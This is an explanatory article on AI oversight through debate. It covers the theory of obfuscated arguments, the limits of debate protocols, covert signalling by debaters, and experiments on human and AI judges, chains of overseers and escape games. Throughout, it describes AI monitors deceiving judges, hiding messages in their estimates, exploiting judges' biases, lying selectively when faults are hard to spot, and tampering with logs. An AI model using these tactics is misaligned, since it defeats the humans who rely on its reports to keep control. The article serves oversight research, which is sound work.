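The last step looks easy to judge when it is 0 OR 1. In a real dispute, the judge might have to decide whether billing software has a normal reason to contact a certain address. Irving and colleagues imagined a debate over a mathematical proof thousands of pages long, which narrows to whether one statement follows from three others. The judge might not know what the words in those statements mean, but could perhaps still check the logic. The researchers expected this account to "leave readers uneasy".

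The facts used in the last step must also be genuine. As Irving and colleagues point out, two systems cannot usefully debate how a coin landed if the judge never sees the coin. In their one small experiment, debaters chose which pixels of a handwritten digit to show a simple image classifier but could not fake them, and debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent. The manager's evidence is activity logs, and some of the agents in the Hugging Face break-in tried to tamper with theirs.

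That leaves the assumption that an honest side can find the false step, which has caused researchers the most trouble.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that, while testing debate with human debaters, they ran into obfuscated arguments and could not fix the problem. An obfuscated argument contains a flaw that neither the judge nor an honest opponent can locate in practice.

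For example, A might claim that 8,633 is prime because it has no prime factor from 2 to 47 and none from 48 to 92. Those ranges are enough because a number that is not prime must have a prime factor no larger than its square root, which here is just under 93. B can try the candidates, find that 89 × 97 = 8,633, and object to the claim about 48 to 92. But suppose the number is instead the product of two primes that are each hundreds of digits long. B can still use a quick test to learn that the number is not prime, and so that A's argument is wrong somewhere. To say which range contains the factor, however, B would have to make progress towards finding it, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that. If B guesses, A splits the chosen range and B has to guess again, so B will almost certainly end up disputing a true statement and lose.

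Barnes and Christiano did not expect this argument to defeat debate, since B could explain to the judge that finding factors is much harder than testing for primes. They were worried by physics questions, where obfuscated arguments looked just like honest ones. As far as they could tell, a debater could build one for every physics question they were studying. The debater supports a false answer with a related claim that sounds like something an honest person would say and has about an even chance of being true, then supports that claim with another of the same kind. After many rounds of this, the debater either is defending something true or has made enough false assumptions for the original answer to follow easily. The debater doesn't need to know which assumptions are false, so questioning the debater would not reveal them.

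Honest arguments could be just as long. One had about 30 parts with less than half of it written out, and the largest disagreement over any final part was between confidence levels of roughly 100 and 96 per cent. The judge would often have had to be at least 99 per cent sure to side with the honest debater on such parts.

Suppose A defends the update with an argument of 10,000 steps. B has seen many faulty updates and is confident this one is faulty too, but can't say which step is wrong. If the manager ignores objections that name no step, a dishonest A can win by making the faulty step hard to find. But accepting such objections would let a dishonest B block every safe update by insisting that there must be a mistake somewhere.

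Barnes and Christiano concluded that people could trust an argument only if it was small enough for the debaters to find any flaw, or robust enough to be wrong only if it had many flaws. Debaters limited to polynomial time can help the judge decide only problems in the class MA, where one side can write out the whole argument and a judge who may make random choices can check it in polynomial time. This is far short of the original hope of PSPACE.

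### Debaters with limited computing power

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which honesty takes only a little more work than solving the problem, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. If an honest solution takes T steps, each honest debater does on the order of T log T work, and the number of human judgments needed to settle the debate stays constant as T grows. The protocols require A to write out a complete argument in steps that a person could check. A then gains nothing from obfuscation, because B can go through every step. But A would have to document how and why every piece of the update works, and the guarantee does not extend to superhuman reasoning that nobody can write out in that form.

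One version of the protocol allows for disagreement among people. In a review of research on caffeine and learning, A might exclude a study and estimate that 75 per cent of people would see a clear flaw in it. If B objects, human raters vote, and A wins if the share is close enough to 75 per cent. This version requires that small shifts in such percentages have only a limited effect on the final answer. If no single judgment's probability shifts by more than ε, the final probability must shift by less than K times ε. The number of human judgments grows with K², and even when K is 1, settling one objection takes about 20 million of them with the numbers printed in the protocol. Those numbers were chosen for the proof, and a practical version would presumably need far fewer judgments, but the theorem does not show how few.

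Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025, does not require the full write-up. A splits a claim into sub-claims, and B gives each one a probability instead of picking out a false one. A then selects a sub-claim and says whether B's probability for it is too high or too low. They repeat these steps on that sub-claim, and a person judges the last one. A is rewarded at the start for agreeing with B's first estimate, but after that gains only by catching B's errors and naming their direction.

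Suppose A splits a false claim into 100 sub-claims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. B gives each a 1 per cent chance of being false. A selects one, almost certainly a true one, so B is off by one percentage point. If the same thing happens in the next round, B is off by a hundredth of a point, and A scores almost nothing. So A loses when neither side can find the flaw, whereas in ordinary debate B would lose.

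An honest A can win only if its argument is stable. Suppose each sub-claim's answer has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, and the errors can occur in any combination. The argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion then has a probability of at most ρ × ε of changing. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the claim is that most studies support a drug, and two-thirds of them do. Overturning the majority would take flaws in a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the favourable ones, so ρ is 4. B can defeat an unstable argument, even a correct one, by giving low probabilities to many of its sub-claims. The protocol therefore rejects some true claims, but on average an honest B defeats false ones, whether or not they are obfuscated. The current version of the paper corrects an earlier definition of stability that made the main theorem wrong.

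The claim "this update contains no hidden fault" is naturally unstable. It amounts to saying that every part is harmless, so one bad part makes it false. With 10,000 parts, ρ is 10,000, because the claim can be certain to be false while each part has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being the bad one. Splitting the parts in two at each stage lowers ρ to 2 per stage, but the sensitivity multiplies across the 14 stages needed, reaching 16,384. A could do better by adding redundancy, such as overlapping tests, so that no single mistake decides the outcome. It is unclear how much that would help against a fault designed to pass tests.

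*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler protocol and shows that this condition is hard to escape. B may either show that A's split is too fragile, in which case A loses, or challenge a sub-claim chosen at random. If A says that two-thirds of studies support the drug when at most half do, at least a quarter of the studies A counts as favourable are not, so each random challenge has at least a 1 in 4 chance of exposing the lie. If A says that 50 studies out of 99 support it, B might have to check all 50 to find a false one. Honesty is the best strategy for both sides on every question, whereas the 2025 protocol protected against false claims only on average.

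Over d rounds of splitting, each attempt by B catches a lie with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, so B needs on the order of ρᵈ attempts, and somewhat more to be nearly certain. With 99 sub-claims per split, three rounds and a ρ of 4, ρᵈ is 64, while checking every final sub-claim would take 970,299 checks. But Li and colleagues proved that no protocol can do substantially better than ρᵈ if it can use human judgment only by asking for answers or predicting them. When one bad part is enough to make the claim false, ρ equals the number of parts and the saving disappears. The 23-bit bound still holds, but it limits only what the judge reads, not the work of finding the step.

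A claim may not need a rival monitor if it is robust, meaning that a few wrong human answers would not change the result. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) constructs proofs in which a single AI system convinces the judge of such claims. A company could try to achieve this robustness by rephrasing each question, or by putting it to several people and taking the majority answer. However, such proofs cannot cover every computation.

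### When the person checking makes mistakes

Most of this theory treats human answers as correct by definition. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) instead allows for human error. A single AI system defends a claim while a person tests it with a series of small checks, any of which the person may misread. The person rejects the claim at the first failed check and accepts it after enough passes.

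Let q be the greatest chance that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly, and let c be the least chance that the person does carry it out correctly. In the worst case, every botched check counts as a pass, so a false claim passes with probability at most

1 − c(1 − q).

Multiplying this figure over all the checks gives an upper limit on the chance of accepting a false claim. A true claim also has to pass every check. If the AI system gives an adequate answer with probability at least a, the chance of accepting a true claim after n checks is at least (a × c)ⁿ. Extra checks therefore keep out more false claims but weaken the guarantee that true ones are accepted.

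In one worked example, a person reviews the claimed product of two matrices, which are grids of numbers. The targets are to accept at most 5 per cent of false claims and reject at most 10 per cent of true ones.

| Review | Accepts a false claim, at most | Accepts a true claim, at least |
|---|---|---|
| One complete check | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| Five small random checks | 3.3% | 91.1% |

Only the five small checks meet both targets, but this result depends on how taxing Zhang and colleagues assumed each check to be. If the complete check is half as taxing as they assumed, it meets both targets too. No people took part, so the figures illustrate the formulas and do not measure human reliability.

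The small checks work well because each one catches a wrong product at least half the time. Random checks are much less likely to catch a single hidden fault. If the update breaks one of 1,000 requirements, a random check has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it. Cutting the chance of missing it to 5 per cent would take about 3,000 random checks, three times as many as checking every requirement once. If a rival monitor can locate the broken requirement, the manager needs to check only that one.

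But the rival also chooses which step the manager checks. Suppose the manager would misjudge only 10 steps in a million. With random checks, that would hardly matter. In a debate, a dishonest B could point to one of those 10 steps and beat an honest A. Winning by exploiting the judge's errors and biases, instead of by being right, is called judge hacking. In a debate, c must therefore be the manager's reliability on the worst step an opponent can find, which could be much lower than the manager's average reliability. Zhang and colleagues require c to hold whatever the AI system says, and they leave each user of the method to justify the number. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues considered it an open problem whether debate can tolerate a judge who is wrong about some limited set of questions. Finding out how often judges go wrong requires experiments with people and with AI judges.

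### Accurate statements that steer the judge

A debate can end in the right verdict and still mislead the judge about something else. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, describe a debate over whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, so the debater who says so should win. But that debater can choose among many true points, and may pick the ones that hint at neglected maintenance. The judge then forms a view about who is to blame, even though no one asked about blame or tested that view.

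Holland and colleagues proved that a debater can send a hidden message in doubly-efficient debate when human judgments are probabilities. The debater reports an estimate at every step, and the judge has to tolerate small errors because even honest estimates are inexact. The debater can therefore shift every estimate slightly up or slightly down, depending on which of two messages it is sending. If the shifts are small enough, each report stays within the tolerance and the debater's chance of winning barely changes. The information about the message grows at least in proportion to the number of steps times the square of the shift, until the whole message has been sent. With K equal to 1, the proof covers shifts of up to 1/2,400, so the message could take millions of steps to send.

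The theorem measures what the transcript reveals, and does not show that a judge would notice the message or act on it. Still, true statements could harm the manager. If the update is faulty and both monitors say so, A could describe the fault accurately while choosing details that make B's earlier reports look careless. The manager would make the right decision today but might wrongly believe A over B next week. The rules of debate give B no reward for objecting, since A's statements are true and the verdict is correct.

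As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let the opponent object to a pattern of errors in one direction as well as to a single bad estimate. The judge averages the errors over a window of recent steps, where honest errors tend to cancel out but deliberate nudges do not. A debater whose nudges exceed a threshold has at most a 1 in 150 chance of winning, and the threshold falls as the window gets longer. An honest debater with a true claim still wins at least 3 times in 5. The method gives the judge more to check, and it works only because the reports are numbers that the judge can compare with human answers. It would not help if A sent the manager a paragraph in which every sentence was true, because there would be no errors to average.

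## How well do people judge between disagreeing AI systems in experiments?

Experimenters test how often people judge such disputes correctly by having two advisers argue for opposite answers to a question. The experimenters know the right answer, but the judges don't. They usually compare this debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, which is right half the time. With only monitor A, the manager would be in a consultancy. When B contradicts A, the manager is judging a debate, and the experiments measure how much a second adviser like B helps.

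### Debates about a story the judge has not read

In early experiments in 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one and two turns did not make judges more accurate on hard reading-comprehension questions, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026).

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had more success with longer debates between skilled people. Their 19 participants, most of them experienced in competitive debating, took turns as debaters and judges. Each question was about a science-fiction story of roughly 28,000 characters and had one correct answer and one tempting wrong one. Only the debaters could read the story. Because it was fiction, judges had almost no prior knowledge to rely on, and in 91 per cent of debates they began 45 to 55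 per cent sure of either answer.

The judge did have quotations from the story as hard evidence. A debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation, and the software highlighted genuine quotations. The judge could be sure that the highlighted words were in the story, but not that they meant what the debater claimed. If one debater quotes a captain threatening to leave a crewman behind, the opponent can quote the next line, in which the captain goes back for him. The manager would need something similar, such as an activity log that both monitors can quote and neither can alter.

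Judges were right in 84 per cent of 154 debates and in 74 per cent of 96 consultancies. The best achievable score was probably about 92 per cent, because a few questions were ambiguous or had a wrong answer marked as correct. Debates were also about a third shorter, and the debaters revealed only 3.5 per cent of the story on average. A dishonest consultant fooled the judge 40 per cent of the time. (The comparison was not perfectly controlled, since the team added consultancy partway through and the mix of participants changed over the months.)

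The advantage disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. Judges were right in 78 per cent of its debates and 80 per cent of its consultancies, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much of the story as people did and often repeated itself. It was also bad at deceiving judges, who were right 87 per cent of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer but only 74 per cent of the time when it argued for the right one, perhaps because its lies were clumsy. Debate can't improve much on consultancy if judges can already spot a consultant's lies.

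In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues also used a hidden text and got better results from AI debaters. Carro and colleagues summarize the study as finding that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and that making the debaters more persuasive helped further. But Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) note in *Confirmation bias* that when Khan's judges had a single adviser, they agreed more often with stronger advisers and became less accurate as a result.

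Michael and colleagues also looked at why their judges went wrong. Each format with human advisers produced only about 25 wrong verdicts, so the percentages are rough, and one verdict could have several causes. In 46 per cent of the wrong debate verdicts, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. In 38 per cent, the judge missed a clear argument that the honest debater had made, and in 25 per cent the judge stopped after a single round. In consultancy, the most common problem was that the judge never got the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant (52 per cent of the wrong verdicts). More capable advisers should fail to use important evidence less often, but they should also be better at hiding it.

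In another 8 per cent of the wrong debate verdicts, the judge had just switched sides and ended the debate before anyone could answer the new reasoning. A manager who has just changed their mind could easily avoid this error by letting both monitors reply once more.

Judges were also overconfident. Even in human debates, the verdicts they gave with at least 95 per cent confidence were right only 88 per cent of the time. Each judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for every extra round they asked for. A judge who says 50 per cent at the outset and stops gets −1, while one who is 99 per cent sure of the wrong answer gets about −6.6. Judges averaged −0.89 in human debates and −1.24 in human consultancies, where they had a single adviser. Judges in consultancies would have scored better on average by answering 50 per cent at the start,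 partly because the sessions were long and partly because confident mistakes lowered scores so much.

### Debates about things people already believe

People have no opinion about a story they have never seen, but a manager may well have one about an update, especially if the last fifty were fine. Two later experiments used topics on which judges already had views.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge claims such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones. The advisers were copies of GPT-4o with access to relevant sources. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent over 448 debates and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent over 448 consultancies.

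Debate beat consultancy by 15.2 points for people with mainstream views and by only 4.7 for sceptics, a difference that could be chance. Both groups gained about 7 points from debate. The results differed because consultancy made the mainstream group less accurate and the sceptics more accurate. The sceptics also started out nearly as accurate as the others (62 per cent against 64), so their general outlook was a poor guide to how they would judge a particular claim.

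When a single adviser, or consultant, argued for a falsehood to a judge who had been right, the judge gave up the right answer 51 per cent of the time. Having a rival adviser present made judges less likely to give up a correct answer. Judges with mainstream views did so in 8.6 per cent of debates, compared with 22.9 per cent of consultancies, where they heard from only one adviser.

But hearing from a rival AI can also help people hold on to a mistaken belief. Among people who began at least 70 per cent confident in a wrong answer, 33 per cent changed their minds after a debate and 42 per cent after a consultancy. That difference could be due to chance, but confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, would also predict it. A manager who is sure that the update is safe can use A's report to dismiss B's.

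Carro and colleagues ran a larger experiment, with 507 people across several formats. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as supersonic aircraft. About half of the participants began with a false general belief about their topic, for instance that supersonic aircraft have never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated a more specific claim, each taking three turns of up to 100 words.

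Among people who answered the same question before and after reading a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. With a single consultant, it went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. The gain from debate was statistically significant, but the group started below 50 per cent. If the debate had only confused people into guessing, their accuracy would still have risen to about 50 per cent, which is over half of the gain. The percentages also imply that this group had only about 92 people, so its true final accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 47 to 68 per cent, which is not clearly better than guessing.

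Other participants read a debate about one claim and then answered a question about a related one. Their accuracy was 50.6 per cent before the debate and 58.4 per cent after it. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit carries over to related questions, but the result was not statistically significant.

| Experiment | Advisers | Accuracy with one adviser | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
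| Michael and colleagues | Skilled people | about 50% → 74% | about 50% → 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | about 50% → 80% | about 50% → 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |

In three of the four rows, judges with two advisers were about 10 points more accurate than judges with one. Accuracy with two advisers varied much more, from 58 to 84 per cent. The highest figure comes from the design in which skilled people argued over a fixed text that they could quote but not fake. The tasks differ in too many ways to show that the fixed text explains the higher accuracy, but the result fits the theory, in which a debate has to end in something the judge can check.

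### Panels of judges

A company could ask several people instead of relying on one manager. Carro and colleagues grouped the answers of people who had read debates to calculate how they would have done by voting. A simple majority would have been right 43.1 per cent of the time before the debate and 62.5 per cent after it. With votes weighted by confidence, the figures would have been 45.8 and 65.3 per cent.

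These gains of nearly 20 points are the largest in the experiment, but most of the improvement came from reading the debate. The people whose answers went into the votes were individually right about 61 per cent of the time after reading it, so voting added a point or two, and weighting by confidence about four.

In theory a vote could do a little better than that. If three judges are each right with probability p and make their mistakes independently, the chance that the majority is right is

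p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

With p at 0.61, this comes to 0.66. But the judges have all read the same debate, so an argument that fools one is likely to fool the others. If a dishonest monitor is persuasive enough to bring p down to 0.45, the formula gives 0.43, so a panel would do worse than a single judge.

Discussing the debate did not improve people's accuracy. Groups of two to four people talked for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator, and their accuracy went from 63.0 to 62.2 per cent. In another version, each person deliberated with two AI systems that argued for opposite statements, and the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

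Confidence was more useful as a filter. Of the judgments people made with at least 75 per cent confidence, 74 per cent were right. Raising the threshold to 85 per cent increased accuracy only to 75 per cent and left just 28 per cent of the judgments. A company that acted only on confident verdicts would make fewer mistakes but would need another way to settle most of its disputes.

### Winning without being right

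Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tried judge hacking on people deliberately. They had AI systems debate four detective stories with known solutions, one side accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect whom many readers of the story had also suspected. Neither side could invent facts. The researchers then rewrote one side's speeches using one of four techniques:

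- anchoring, which exploits the weight people give to whatever they hear first
- logical fallacies, such as a false choice between two options
- jargon that adds no information
- extra length

They gave the technique to the side that was right in some debates and to the side that was wrong in others. Each of 369 people read one debate and named the culprit.

The techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. If readers would otherwise have split evenly, the side using the techniques would win about 59 per cent of the time. Estimates for individual techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant alone, because too few people saw each one.

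The 8.6-point effect may be larger than such tricks usually achieve. Before showing the debates to people, Liu and colleagues tested them on six AI judges and kept only those in which the manipulation moved at least one judge in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction. But the manipulation was also quite mild. It mainly changed the presentation, it didn't adapt to the reader, and no system had been trained on thousands of human verdicts to find out what works.

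Readers were right 63 per cent of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41 per cent when it spoke second. This difference looks larger than the effect of the manipulation. However, each story kept the same speaking order in every version, so the comparison is between two pairs of stories, and the first pair may have been easier. Showing A's report first to one reader and B's first to another would guard against an order effect with almost no extra effort.

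Only 30 per cent of readers could say afterwards which side had used a technique. Those who could had chosen that side 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for the other readers. Noticing the technique may have protected them. But they identified the side after giving their verdict, and some may have been more willing to see a technique in the side they had rejected.

Among the people who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for those who did not. Some stories may have contained better physical evidence than others, but the result still suggests that the manager should ask each monitor which line of the log supports its report, and give less weight to how well the report is written.

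### When the adviser is usually right

Companies would soon drop a monitor that was wrong half the time, so people will mostly deal with systems they know are usually right. Recchia and colleagues recreated this condition in an experiment with 192 people, who answered questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants could question an AI model at length and knew that it was correct most of the time. The model's own answer was right on exactly three of each person's four questions.

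People were right 71 per cent of the time. If they had always accepted the model's answer, they would have been right 75 per cent of the time.

Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers, much like a very short debate. This made them less deferential. After the conversation, they typically multiplied the odds they gave to the model's answer by about 3, compared with 5 for the other participants. They did better on questions that the model had got wrong, but not detectably better overall. When a system is right three times out of four, people have three times as many chances to lose accuracy by doubting a correct answer as to gain it by doubting a wrong one. In a second study, participants checked an AI system's answers online and became more confident in them, even the wrong ones.

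The same trade-off appears when a second AI system warns people about the first. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) gave 120 people four decisions to make with an AI adviser: whom to hire, what files to share with a coding agent, which strategy to pitch to a board and where to invest. In two of the decisions, the adviser had a hidden goal, such as steering the person to a fund with high fees. Some participants also had a warden, a weaker AI system that read the conversation and sent them private warnings.

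People made the choice the hostile adviser was steering them towards 65.4 per cent of the time without a warden and 30.4 per cent of the time with one. The effect was clear in three of the scenarios but weaker and not statistically significant in hiring. The warden also raised false alarms, and when the adviser was honest, people with a warden made the choice it was helping them towards 8.6 percentage points less often.

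Whether that is a good bargain depends on how common hostile advisers are. If a fraction h of advisers is hostile, and a successful manipulation costs as much as a good decision lost to a false alarm, the warden is worth having only if

35.0 × h > 8.6 × (1 − h),

which means that h has to be above about 20 per cent. In the experiment it was 50 per cent. If only 1 adviser in 100 were hostile, manipulation would have to cost about 24 times as much as a lost good decision. For a takeover attempt it obviously would, and for a slightly worse investment it might not. (This is a little hard on the warden, since some people it alarmed did something sensible, such as sharing a single file instead of a whole folder.)

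The warden resembles monitor B, so the result gives some reason to hope that people would not ignore B. But the hostile adviser never saw the warnings and so could not deny them, whereas A can tell the manager that B is mistaken. The warden was also always on the participant's side. Wachowiak and colleagues did not test a hostile warden that warns people against an honest adviser, and the false alarms suggest that such a warden could succeed.

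### Chess players with lying advisers

Some hobbyists have tested the problem in chess, where a stronger player can see things that a weaker one can't. *Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) describes a game in which a weak player, Alex, faced a computer with advice from three much better players. One adviser, Zane, was honest, and the other two were secretly trying to make Alex lose.

Alex won but misidentified the honest adviser, giving a 70 per cent probability to one of the liars. That liar had given mostly good advice to build trust and planned to betray Alex later, but the computer's position collapsed before he could. At one point he invented a danger to Alex's queen to discredit a move that Zane supported. The danger turned out to be real, so the lie saved Alex from a serious mistake and made the liar look better informed. Alex said afterwards that judging a suggested move had been much easier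 than finding the best move unaided.

A second game had the opposite result. The player was new to chess, and the advisers were stronger than in the first game. Running out of time, the player took a liar's advice to capture a rook, though the honest adviser insisted that this was a terrible blunder. The player soon lost, and said afterwards that they had been sure the adviser they followed was lying. Two games prove very little, but they show that spotting the liar and making the right decision are separate problems, and the manager needs to solve only the second.

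For a related test in *AI debate* (2023), Richard Willis played the part of two AI chess advisers, one honest and one deceptive. A reader of moderate chess strength could question both about a position, but the advisers would not reply to each other. After long questioning, the reader trusted the deceptive adviser, with 75 per cent confidence, and chose a move that turned a good position into a bad one. Willis afterwards pointed out two weak points in the deceptive adviser's case that the reader had never asked the honest adviser about. In a debate, the honest adviser could have raised them unprompted.

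### What the experiments leave out

None of these experiments used advisers that were superhuman at the task. The advisers knew things the judges did not, but someone who had read the story or looked up the study could usually follow the whole dispute. The results therefore probably overstate how well people would judge between superhuman monitors. The main evidence against this is that judges did better with skilled human debaters than with GPT-4. But those debaters were arguing about short stories, where the honest side can usually find the passage it needs, whereas even a skilled debater can't find the flaw in an obfuscated argument. AI systems trained to be honest may also lie badly when an experimenter tells them to, as GPT-4 did, which would further inflate the judges' results.

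Low stakes probably bias the results the other way. Liu's participants could earn an extra 50 cents for naming the right culprit, and Rahman's spent about 11 minutes on each claim. A company facing a possible disaster could use trained judges, give them more time and make them hear every reply. The better half of Michael's judges were each right in at least 90 per cent of human debates, so choosing judges carefully might help a lot. These measures would help only if the company actually gave judges enough time, and the second chess game shows what can happen when judges don't have it.

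The lying advisers also had no aims of their own. In the debates and consultancies, the experimenters decided who would defend the wrong answer and on which question, so the results average over lies that were easy and hard to detect. A monitor that wanted a faulty update to go through could wait for one that the manager was especially likely to misjudge. If the manager is right 84 per cent of the time on average but only 50 per cent of the time on updates to the encryption code, the monitor could lie only about those updates. The experiments therefore probably overstate how well people would judge such a monitor. They may also do so because most of the judges knew that one side had to be wrong, which gave them reason to be suspicious from the start.

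The even split between true and false answers is also a problem when faults are rare. Suppose the manager is as good as Michael's judges, right 84 per cent of the time whichever monitor is correct, and decides that B's warning is true. If 95 in 100 such updates are safe, the odds of a fault are (0.05/0.95) × (0.84/0.16), or about 0.28, which is a 22 per cent chance. The update is still probably safe, though a 22 per cent chance of a fault may be reason enough not to install it. If the manager sides with A instead, the update is about 99 per cent likely to be safe. The 84 per cent figure is therefore too high for a verdict that the warning is true and too low for a verdict that the update is safe.

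Finally, experimenters can score a verdict only if somebody knows the answer, so they have to leave out claims that nobody can check, such as a report that an AI system will stay loyal after people give it more power. On such claims, the honest side is less likely to have a decisive quotation or log entry to show. Michael's judges also learned the correct answer after every debate and could adjust, much as ground-truth feedback helped people discount a bad adviser in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. Without that feedback, a judge could keep believing the wrong monitor and never find out. The experiments therefore probably also overstate how well people would judge in practice.

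## Can weaker AI systems judge between stronger ones for us?

A chain of overseers is one way to give the manager a reason to trust a third AI system, C, to judge A and B. People start with an AI system they have grounds to trust, perhaps because it is too limited to carry out a plot, and have it judge a slightly stronger one. If the stronger one passes, people trust it too and have it judge an even stronger one, until the chain reaches systems as capable as A and B.

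Experiments with weak AI judges directly test a link in such a chain. Researchers also use these judges as stand-ins for people, who are slow and expensive. Carro and colleagues analysed more than 75,000 decisions by AI systems, about 150 times the number of human decisions they analysed. Training a model by debate takes too many verdicts for human judges to be practical.

Results about AI judges are better evidence about chains than about human managers, because the two kinds of judge differ. An AI judge may have seen the answer in its training data, while a manager would not have. It may also have the same blind spots as the systems it judges, especially if they come from the same developer. And in most experiments the judge doesn't learn from its mistakes, whereas a manager who has fallen for a trick once may spot it the next time.

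### What each extra step costs

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often a chain would hold. They treated oversight as a contest between an overseer and a system trying to get past it, and gave each side an Elo rating, the measure that chess players use. If the overseer's rating is O and the other system's is S, the overseer wins with probability

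1 / (1 + 10^((S − O)/400)).

Equal ratings give 50 per cent. An overseer 400 points behind wins about 9 per cent of the time.

A system's skill at one contest can differ from its general ability, so Engels and colleagues measured the two separately. They measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They expected skill at a contest to stay flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rise in a straight line as general ability increases, then level off once the model plays as well as anyone can. They had models play four games, fitted this pattern to the results, and used it to predict how often a chain would succeed if the final system were 400 points above the first overseer in general ability.

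| Game | Overseer's task | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five players find the secret killer among them | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the debater who is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

A judge who tossed a coin would score 50 per cent in Debate, so its large lead over the other games means less than it seems to. Backdoor Code is closest to the manager's problem, and its 10 per cent may be too low. The models in the study spanned only 274 points, so the prediction extends the fitted lines well beyond the data. In the games, even the strongest attackers did not do significantly better than 50 per cent against the weakest reviewers. Stronger attackers won more often because they more often wrote a hidden fault that worked, but they were no better at getting a working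 fault past the reviewer. If that pattern holds, their advantage should shrink once nearly all attackers can write a working fault.

Every step has to succeed, so the chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the chances at each step. In one of the paper's illustrations, the system to be judged is 500 points above the trusted one in general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill at the game for either side. The game favours the overseer, who would be 200 points ahead against a system of equal general ability. If the trusted system judges the strongest one directly, it is 500 − 200 = 300 points behind. With n equal steps, the overseer at each step is 500/n − 200 points behind.

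| Steps | Overseer's position at each step | Success at each step | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 points behind | 15.1% | 15.1% |
| 2 | 50 points behind | 42.9% | 18.4% |
| 3 | 33 points ahead | 54.8% | 16.4% |
| 5 | 100 points ahead | 64.0% | 10.7% |
| 10 | 150 points ahead | 70.3% | 3.0% |

Smaller steps are each more likely to succeed, but using more of them creates more chances to fail. This chain succeeds at most 18.4 per cent of the time, when it has two steps. However small the steps, the overseer's lead never exceeds 200 points, so each step succeeds at most 76 per cent of the time. For a ten-step chain to succeed 90 per cent of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99 per cent of the time, which would require a lead of nearly 800 points. If the game favours neither side at equal ability, adding steps only lowers the chain's chance of success.

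Multiplying the steps' success rates assumes that the steps are independent, which they may not be. If both steps of the two-step chain always succeeded or failed together, the chain would hold 42.9 per cent of the time instead of 18.4, but the second step would no longer be a separate check.

A larger problem is that winning one of these games is not enough to extend the chain of oversight. To extend it, people must be able to trust the stronger system as the next overseer, and catching one fault that the system planted does not make it honest. Engels and colleagues told their models to deceive and did not test whether a deceptive model becomes a reliable judge after it loses.

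A chain may also have to hold again for each new generation of AI systems. Engels and colleagues measure the accumulated risk with a half-life, the time until the chance of having lost control reaches 50 per cent. With one chain a year and a 5 per cent chance of failure each time, the half-life is about 13.5 years.

### When a critic helps an AI judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested a single link, with a weaker model judging a stronger one, on tasks that a computer can mark. The strong model solved a programming problem or a logic puzzle. The same model, acting as a critic, then said whether it agreed with the solution and why, and the weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison, a form of consultancy, the judge heard only from the solver. The judge could see the whole problem in both cases, so a critic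 could help only by pointing out something the judge had missed.

They scored the judges by macro-F1, which penalises a judge for giving nearly everything the same verdict. For each verdict, "correct" and "incorrect", precision (P) is the share of those verdicts that were right, and recall (R) is the share of the solutions deserving that verdict that received it. The F1 score for the verdict is

2PR / (P + R),

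and macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. Suppose 60.8 per cent of solutions are correct and a lazy judge approves them all. Its accuracy is 60.8 per cent. Its F1 is 0.756 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is only 0.378.

| Author and critic | Judge | Task | Change from consultancy to debate, in points of macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
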